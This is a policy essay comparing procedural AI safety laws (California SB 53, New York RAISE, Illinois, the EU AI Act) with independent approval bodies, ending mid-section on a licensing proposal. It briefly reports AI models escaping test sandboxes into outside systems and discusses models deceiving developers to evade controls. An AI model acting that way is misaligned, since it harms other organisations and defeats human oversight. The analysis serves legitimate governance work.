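# Governing AI development: enforceable procedural rules or decisions by independent bodies

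## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The company that trains it, called its developer, decides when training starts, who may use the model and on what terms. Few laws in the United States take these decisions away from developers. Some states have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans, but Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models, and the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements.

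Definitions of the term vary. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of a longer white paper from 2023, reserve it for highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone design a chemical weapon. A legislature can't easily use that definition, because nobody knows a model's abilities before the model exists. Most laws instead cover models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which the developer can calculate in advance. The number is 10^26 in California's law and 10^25 in the EU's. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that US bills often add a test of computing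 cost or revenue, while EU regulators can also designate smaller models. Few companies fall under any of these definitions. Anderljung and colleagues expected the computing power for one such model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### From the training run to withdrawal

The first decision is whether to start a large training run. The developer knows its budget, its data and how smaller models turned out. It can forecast fairly well how accurately the new model will predict text, but not which skills the model will have. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Researchers have repeatedly seen abilities appear or improve suddenly, and have found others later by giving a finished model tools or more training. If the developer waits, it loses time and perhaps its place in the market, but it can always start later.

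A training run takes weeks or months, so the developer also decides, usually by default, whether to continue. Engineers save copies of the model along the way and can test them. A worrying result is a reason to pause, and the company can later resume from a saved copy. Reassuring results are less informative because later training may add the ability being tested for.

The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have it write software, run experiments or help build its successor. Outsiders know least about this stage because there is no product for them to examine. Events in 2026 suggest that a model can cause harm outside the company even without being released. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes OpenAI's disclosure that models under cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environments,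 reached the internet and entered external systems; Anthropic later reported several cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during testing. These incidents happened during tests, but the same concern applies to everyday internal use. Although a company can switch off an internal model in minutes, doing so does not undo a breach of another organisation's systems.

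The release decision gets most of the attention. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of options, from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with safeguards such as limits on how the model responds to risky instructions, to no deployment until the risk has come down. At this stage the developer has its fullest set of test results, but it still doesn't know what millions of users will try. People have found ways round the refusals that developers train into models, and whether a request is harmful may depend on context that the company never sees.

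How the developer releases the model matters as much as whether it does. A model that runs only on the developer's own servers stays under its control. The developer can instead publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. It can later take down the original file and change the licence, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Those copies go on working, and their holders can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect and can happen before release.

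Developers can therefore make the last decision, to restrict or withdraw a model, only for models they still host. They can shut out a class of users, remove a feature or retire the model. Customers who built products on it lose them, which is one reason to hesitate. These steps also don't undo what users have already done with the model's output. Developers often get new information at this stage, as users find abilities that the tests missed, and Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat the risk assessment whenever that happens.

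At each of the five decisions, taken in order, the developer knows more and can undo less. It can reverse everything before training, when it knows little, but nothing after it publishes the weights, even though it will then learn a great deal. A law that applies only to release would cover the decision made with the most information, but it would miss theft and any harm done during testing or internal use.

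Developers do not make these choices entirely alone, because the federal government can already override them on who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, which can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government used an export-control directive to block people who are not US citizens from Mythos and another model, Fable. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, and they don't cover the decision to train it.

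### Why a developer's choice can differ from the public's

A developer that releases a model early gains revenue, customers and investment, but if something goes badly wrong, much of the damage falls on people who never bought the product. Economists call this an externality, and for frontier models it could be very large. The US bills that CSIS compared use "catastrophic" only for harm on the scale of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars.

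Some invented figures illustrate the gap. Suppose that releasing a model three months early is worth $1 billion to its developer, but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $200 billion and that three more months of testing would have prevented. The expected damage is $2 billion, so on these figures alone it is better to wait. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Even if everyone in the company is careful and honest, early release looks like a gain of at least $0.5 billion.

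Users also benefit from a good model, which is often worth more to them than they pay for it. If early access were worth more than another $1 billion to them, the same calculation would favor early release for the public as a whole, even with the risk included, and a developer that considered only its own gains and losses might be too cautious. Because of externalities, a developer's own gains and losses are an unreliable guide to everyone else's, and relying on them can lead it to move too slowly as well as too fast. The error is most worrying where the possible harm exceeds anything the company could pay.

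Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that waits bears all the losses from waiting, and the public may be no safer if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that race dynamics drive unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who instead described his company as pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. Companies do sometimes stop, but they choose when and for how long.

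The developer is also the main judge of its own product. It designs most of the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. But it lacks some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in a white paper that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they told readers that suspicion of industry bias was healthy, but such bias would presumably have favoured self-regulation.

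### Two ways for the law to respond

One response leaves the decision with the developer and regulates how the company reaches it. Many hospitals do something similar with surgery by requiring a checklist before an operation. The surgical team must stop and confirm who the patient is, what the procedure is and where on the body they will cut. A hospital can discipline a surgeon who skips the list, but the surgeon still decides whether to operate. Under a procedural rule for AI, the developer must likewise test the model, write down how it manages severe risks, publish that document and perhaps report accidents. CSIS found four such duties recurring across the frameworks it compared: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and taking measures to reduce the risks found. A purely procedural rule cannot forbid a release, so a developer that has completed every step may go ahead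 even if it found a serious danger.

The other response moves the decision, or a veto over it, outside the company. New medicines are already governed this way. The manufacturer pays for the trials and submits the results, but may not sell the drug until a regulator has approved it. For AI, the outside body would hold a decision right, the legal power to settle whether a training run, an internal use or a release goes ahead. It might be a government agency, or an independent body whose members neither the developer nor the government of the day can direct or freely remove. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of requiring licences for deployment, and potentially for development too. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models with major security implications would be released only once "proven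 safe"; the order that followed in June made participation voluntary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Both comparisons make their subject look slightly better than it is. A surgical checklist works because surgeons know what usually goes wrong, but the developer of a new frontier model may not. A drug in a warehouse harms no one during the regulator's review, but a model awaiting approval may be in daily use inside the company.

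### The voluntary baseline

Either kind of law has to be judged against what developers already promise voluntarily. In July 2023 seven US companies agreed with the Biden administration to test their products for major risks, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, before release. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (Associated Press, 2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Twenty companies signed further commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

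The Trump administration has stayed with voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 order set up a scheme through which developers can give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In August officials called the leading companies to the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

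The current baseline dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others use. Each company promises four layers of control, whose wording ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

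- Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
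- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Companies outside the six, including Microsoft, have not made even the moral commitment, though Microsoft does have a testing agreement with the government.

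Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that with no definition of independence, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls as its auditor, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the definition is missing.

A narrower gap is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that weak controls work as designed. None of the four layers names a level of risk at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. The board committee comes closest to an outside check, but it is still part of the company, however independent its members are of management.

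Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. The text also leaves room for Congress to turn the four layers into law. As a follow-up, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In mid-October, Gold reported that the task force had adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

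Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards for the controls being audited.

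### Five tests

A law costs money to comply with and administer, so it needs to do better than these promises, and it might do so in five respects. Commitment is the capacity to keep a promise to stop when stopping has become expensive. Enforceability depends on what happens to a developer that doesn't comply. Expertise is whether the people making the decision know enough to make it well. Resistance to capture is how well a regime can keep the regulated companies, or another narrow group, from steering its drafting and daily application towards their own interests. Accountability requires whoever decides to explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

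## Procedural rules: what they require of a developer

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws for developers of frontier models. These laws rely mainly on procedural rules, which govern how a developer makes a decision but leave the outcome to the developer.

A substantive rule restricts the decision itself, for instance by banning the release of any model that can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. New York's legislature passed such a rule in June 2025. The first version of its RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final Act does not contain this ban.

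Courts can also apply a standard after the event. If someone used a model in an attack, the victims could sue, and a court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer has to guess beforehand what a court will consider reasonable, and the ruling comes only after the victims have been harmed. Procedural rules don't replace such lawsuits. California's SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Victims might therefore use a developer's published test results as evidence against it.

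A voluntary commitment can have the same content as a procedural rule, but breaking it has no legal consequences. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 then made the frameworks compulsory for large developers, with civil penalties for failing to publish or follow one.

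### Four kinds of regulation

Regulatory theorists distinguish four kinds of rule by what the law decides and what it leaves to the firm. For example, a regulator could use any of the four to keep fruit juice free of dangerous bacteria.

| Kind of regulation | What the law settles | Possible rule for juice |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The action | Heat the juice to a set temperature for a set time |
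| Performance-based | The result | Sell no juice with more than a set number of bacteria |
| Management-based | The planning | Find the points where bacteria could get in, write a plan to control them and follow it |
| Prior approval | Who decides | Sell no juice until the agency has approved it |

The safety frameworks at the centre of the four AI laws are management-based, meaning that the developer identifies the risks, chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow its own framework. The laws also contain some prescriptive rules, mostly about paperwork. SB 53 lists what a release report must contain, including the languages the model supports, and sets reporting deadlines in days. The EU's AI Act goes further for some other kinds of AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point to its mandatory standard for the statistical properties of the training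 data for certain tools.

SB 53 has no performance standard that defines how much risk is too much. The EU comes closest with its detailed code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, but the code also leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

None of the four laws requires prior approval of a model. From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles prior approval, but the developer can meet the requirement by filing a form and paying a fee, without a favourable judgement on the model.

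### One model under four laws

By 2028, the duties of all four laws will apply to a developer that has annual revenue above $500 million, plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations that year, and wants to offer the model in all four jurisdictions.

| Law | Duties begin | Main recipient of reports |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
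| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general for incidents and audits |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission |

The state laws closely resemble each other. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Act on 27 March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law modelled in significant part on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The details of Illinois law below come from the engrossed bill, which predates the version the governor signed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same starting dates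 for the version sent to him.

Before training, the company needs a published framework. SB 53 requires it to cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The company must also describe how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and only if it would happen because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer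 or user.

California doesn't require the company to announce the training run, and SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework. Illinois requires a disclosure statement, as does New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU asks for more at this stage. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the code of practice must also give the AI Office their framework, which has to meet specified risk-management criteria, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

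A start-up that trains an equally large model with investors' money but has little revenue avoids most of the state duties. Under SB 53, it must publish a basic report at release, report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a framework.

**During training and internal use.** SB 53 does not require the company to run any particular test partway through training, or set a result that would oblige it to stop. It leaves those choices to the company's framework. Once staff begin to use the model, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Illinois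 requires the same summaries on similar terms.

The company's summary of its own assessment is the only regular information the state gets about a model that nobody outside the company can use. That information is limited because the company produces both the assessment and the summary, but before SB 53 developers had no duty in California to provide it.

**At release.** The company has to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model, so it can post the report on the morning of the launch, leaving outsiders no time to read it first. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, if at all, and the other steps it took under its framework. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has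 to describe the character of each redaction, justify it and keep the full text for five years. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) summarises the EU's AI Act as requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks (the Act's term for risks with a large-scale effect on the EU), and report serious incidents. Signatories of the code write this up in a model report, which they normally send to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The AI Office receives much more detail than the public does, whereas most of the information California receives about a release is also on the company's public website.

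California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Signatories of the EU's code have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

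The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines, and it is narrow. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the theft clause wouldn't require the company to report it until someone was hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models under evaluation had escaped and got into other organisations' systems. Reporting these escapes would be compulsory only if they fit one of these four categories. Illinois copies the definition.

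The state can also learn of a problem from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter.

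**Every year**, the company must review its framework. In Illinois, from 2028, it must also hire an outside auditor each year, a duty that Latham & Watkins describe as the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

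Desai complained that the White House accord left the auditor's independence undefined. Illinois has defined at least part of it. A firm that once helped design the developer's controls might still qualify, because past consulting work isn't obviously a financial interest, but the audit report must list any conflicts of interest of the people involved. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and disclosures, and must assess its internal controls. As under the accord, a company with weak standards can therefore pass the audit if it keeps to them.

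### Releasing a model found dangerous

A developer that has followed every step SB 53 requires can still release a model it has found dangerous, unless its own framework forbids it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

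The exception does constrain large developers, at least on paper, because they have to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, releasing one breaks the law. But the company wrote that promise and can remove it. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could lower its standard, release the model the same day and explain afterwards, provided that it made no materially false or misleading statement. It would have to summarise the test results in its transparency report, so customers, journalists and future plaintiffs could learn of the danger. A company might well hold the model back for that reason, but the law wouldn't require it to.

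New York's answer appears to be the same, because its final Act adopts California's framework and transparency report. That answer could change without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the new office in the Department of Financial Services has rulemaking authority, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes as a power to adopt rules needed to implement the Act. The office could probably specify what a framework must contain, but I doubt it could set a minimum safety level, because the legislature removed the Act's own ban.

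Illinois's audit requirement makes such a release more visible, since an auditor would later examine how the company reached its decision and whether it followed its framework. But the audit happens once a year and only produces a report. If the company has published the model's weights, a critical audit would come too late for anyone to do anything about the copies.

The EU's Act obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't say how far. Signatories of the code of practice go further and undertake to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. This is the only substantive rule among the four regimes that applies at the moment of release, though signatories write their own criteria for what counts as acceptable, which is an obvious weakness. It is still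 stricter than California's law, under which a developer's framework could lawfully describe a review before release without promising to act on the result.

### The case for regulating how firms manage risk

Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, offer the fullest defence of laws that leave this much to the developer. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road, and management-based rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore but works only while someone holds it.

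They argue first that a regulator writing a fixed rule must know in advance which actions or results to require. The rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, a ban on using race as an input won't stop a model from discriminating if it learns the same pattern from postcodes, and the ban may keep the developer from noticing the discrimination.

They then argue that AI is too varied for such advance knowledge. The same family of techniques produces cancer screening, film recommendations and chatbots, and the harms differ as much as the uses. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but failed to classify her consistently. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to favor men. No single design standard or test would have caught both problems. AI also changes quickly, as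 developers reconfigure their models and users find new uses for them, so even a good rule may soon be out of date.

They also assume that firms know their own systems better than a regulator does. From these premises they conclude that the law should require firms to look for risks in their products, plan how to reduce them, check whether the plan works and revise it. The regulator then has to supervise the planning rather than understand every model thoroughly.

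The premise about variety is the weakest for frontier models. Coglianese and Crum consider all of AI, but SB 53 covers a handful of companies that build broadly similar models, and its definition of catastrophic risk names three ways harm can come about. A regulator could conceivably write a test for help with biological weapons. The premise about speed holds up better, since such a test would need constant revision. As for knowledge, developers do know more than regulators, but Anderljung and colleagues' unexpected capabilities problem means that they may not know enough, and a plan covers only the dangers that someone at the company has thought of.

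In an earlier article, *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer drew on food safety, industrial safety and pollution to conclude that this kind of regulation suits cases where both the regulated firms differ a good deal from one another and the regulator can't easily measure the results it cares about. The regulator can instead prescribe a technology if the firms are alike, or set a performance standard if it can measure the results.

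Frontier AI meets the first condition only in part, but it clearly meets the second, because nobody can directly measure a model's catastrophic risk. That also makes it hard for a regulator to tell a plan that works from one that merely looks thorough. Coglianese and Lazer themselves warned that it is often unclear what good management consists of, and that regulators using this approach have to get involved at several stages of a firm's work.

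The best-known evidence that compulsory planning changes what firms do comes from pollution laws. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen US states that made manufacturing plants plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She followed about 31,000 plants through their annual reports to a federal inventory of toxic releases, and compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere. Releases at the plants under planning laws fell by roughly 30% relative to the others. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

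A reduction of that size from a duty to plan is impressive, even though states chose whether to adopt the laws and may have differed in other ways. Coglianese and Crum also cite a study that found less foodborne illness after a federal rule required juice producers to plan for contamination.

But the results may not carry over to frontier AI. A plant manager who looks for waste often finds savings, because the company paid for the chemicals that escape, whereas a developer that looks for danger is more likely to find a reason to delay a product. Bennear could also count pounds of chemicals each year, and the plants could see whether their plans were working, but there is no such yearly count for catastrophic risk. The effect at the plants also faded. If that happened because they ran out of easy improvements, the same may happen with AI, where the risks are likely to grow as models improve.

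Coglianese and Crum expect that without continuing oversight, firms will slip into "going through the motions" of planning, so they want regulators or third parties to audit them. For well-understood dangers they accept fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks about self-harm. They also suggest that a regulator might have to approve a firm's management plan for systems with a bad record. SB 53 is weaker than their proposal because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the framework is any good.

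### Principles, rules and the frameworks themselves

A requirement can be general or precise, whether it governs planning or results. Schuett and colleagues compare principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as an obligation to test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its aim, but they are vaguer and cost more to enforce.

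Schuett and colleagues treat principles and detailed rules as ends of a spectrum. They recommend starting mostly with principles and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and the regulator's capacity should be built urgently. They say this advice assumes that safety practices are young, that the risks are poorly understood, and that developers are best placed to invent better practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If these assumptions fail, they would accept more detailed rules from the start.

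The state laws follow only part of this advice. SB 53 doesn't include the principle that systems must be safe, which would bind the developer to a result, however vaguely. It also doesn't ask California's Office of Emergency Services to judge whether a framework is adequate, a job Schuett and colleagues think regulators can do well. New York's rulemaking office and Illinois's auditors are closer to what they had in mind.

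Much therefore depends on what developers put in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They developed 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

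Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

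The companies' shared weaknesses are more informative than their ranking. No company scored above 50% on committing to halt development if safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged the risks material and unjustifiable. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around them.

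Wording like this matters more once a law makes frameworks binding. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking a promise to do something definite, but hardly for breaking a promise to consider doing it, so a careful lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, despite having committed to share those results. SB 53, which was not yet law, would now require a summary of the results at release, but would still let the company drop the thresholds.

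The companies also scored low on independent oversight of safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive responsible for risk, a post that other high-risk industries use to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described something similar in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. Most frameworks left unclear who made the final decision on a measure such as pausing development, or who could veto it.

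SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe the internal governance practices it uses to carry out its framework. Illinois's law will require auditors to assess whether the company has designated senior staff to run its controls and given them real authority. Neither law requires that such staff have the power to stop a release.

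## Transferred decisions: which powers move and what makes a body independent

A law transfers a decision when it gives someone outside the developer's management a say over it. The extent of the transfer depends on which power the outsider receives. Whether the outsider is independent is a separate question, though people who argue about AI regulators often confuse the two. A government minister who can order a company to shut down a model has a transferred power, but she isn't independent, because a president or prime minister can dismiss her. A university laboratory that tests the model and publishes the results may be independent of both the company and the government, but it has no say over what the company does with the model.

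### From seeing to stopping

An outsider can hold any of five powers, which run roughly from weak to strong.

| Power | What the holder can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| See | Inspect the model, the test results or internal documents | Go ahead, whatever the holder finds |
| Advise | Give an opinion that the developer has to hear | Reject the opinion |
| Delay | Hold up a step for a limited time | Go ahead when the time runs out |
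| Veto | Refuse permission for a step not yet taken | Change the model and apply again, or appeal |
| Order a stop | Suspend training, use or release already under way | Carry on until the order arrives, then appeal |

The state laws mostly give officials access to information. California's Office of Emergency Services reads summaries of internal risk assessments, but it can't block a model's release based on them. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will also give an opinion, but even a highly critical one won't stop a release by itself.

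Whether a regulator can block a product or only delay it depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse it. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could start selling. An overworked FDA could therefore do little more than delay a drug. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required companies to wait for the agency's approval even if it missed the deadline.

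A veto requires the developer to persuade the regulator, while a stop order requires the regulator to notice a problem and act. Salvador, in *Certified Safe* (2024), argues that the difference is small, because a regulator that can force recalls also controls what reaches the market. That is plausible for aircraft and for models that run only on their developers' servers. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded a version of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2024 until inspectors had checked it, no airline could have kept flying the planes unnoticed. But a recall comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, so only a veto before publication would have worked.

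Each power also has to apply to a particular decision. A regulator that can veto a model's release may have no authority over its training or internal use.

### Who the decision-maker depends on

A body can depend on the developer, on the government, or on both. The tests of independence are who appoints its members, how long they serve, who can remove them and why, who pays for the body, and where its staff come from. It makes sense to apply each test to both the developer and the government, because protecting a body from one can leave it exposed to the other.

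A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, just as a president can appoint a loyal regulator. Long, staggered terms help with the second problem because no president can appoint every member at once. But long terms offer little protection to members who can be dismissed at any time. Legislators have therefore often combined fixed terms with removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

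Funding also affects independence. An agency funded by annual appropriations depends on Congress, while one funded by fees depends on the companies that pay them, unless the law makes payment compulsory. According to Salvador, slightly more than half of the FDA's 2024 budget for medical product safety came from industry fees. Staff who hope to work for a developer later can also feel pressure, so Salvador suggests a waiting period before a former regulator may join one.

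If Congress gave the secretary of commerce the power to suspend any model, the developer would no longer have the final say. But the secretary would fail nearly every test of independence from the government, since the president appoints her and can dismiss her at any time. The federal government came close to this arrangement in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models without needing the agreement of any independent body.

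Illinois's auditor is almost the reverse. It has no power to stop anything, but it is fairly independent of the government and somewhat less so of the company. The law limits its financial ties to the developer, but the developer, not a state official, chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

### A veto at every stage

*Certified Safe* sets out an unusually detailed design for moving these decisions out of the company. Cole Salvador wrote it in August 2024 as a Harvard undergraduate, with funding from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He proposes approval regulation for both training and release, like the regulation that already governs new medicines. His main model is the FAA's certification of new aircraft types.

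He thinks the approach suits frontier AI because there are few such models and developers all build them in much the same stages, so a regulator can require approval after each one. Companies also know more about their models than they disclose, and having to win approval gives them a reason to disclose more. Finally, thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, so a regulator that first looked at it just before release might be too late.

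The process would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In Salvador's example, a new Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy would run it. For each large project, the agency would set up a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials. The board could approve or refuse the developer's documents at every gate.

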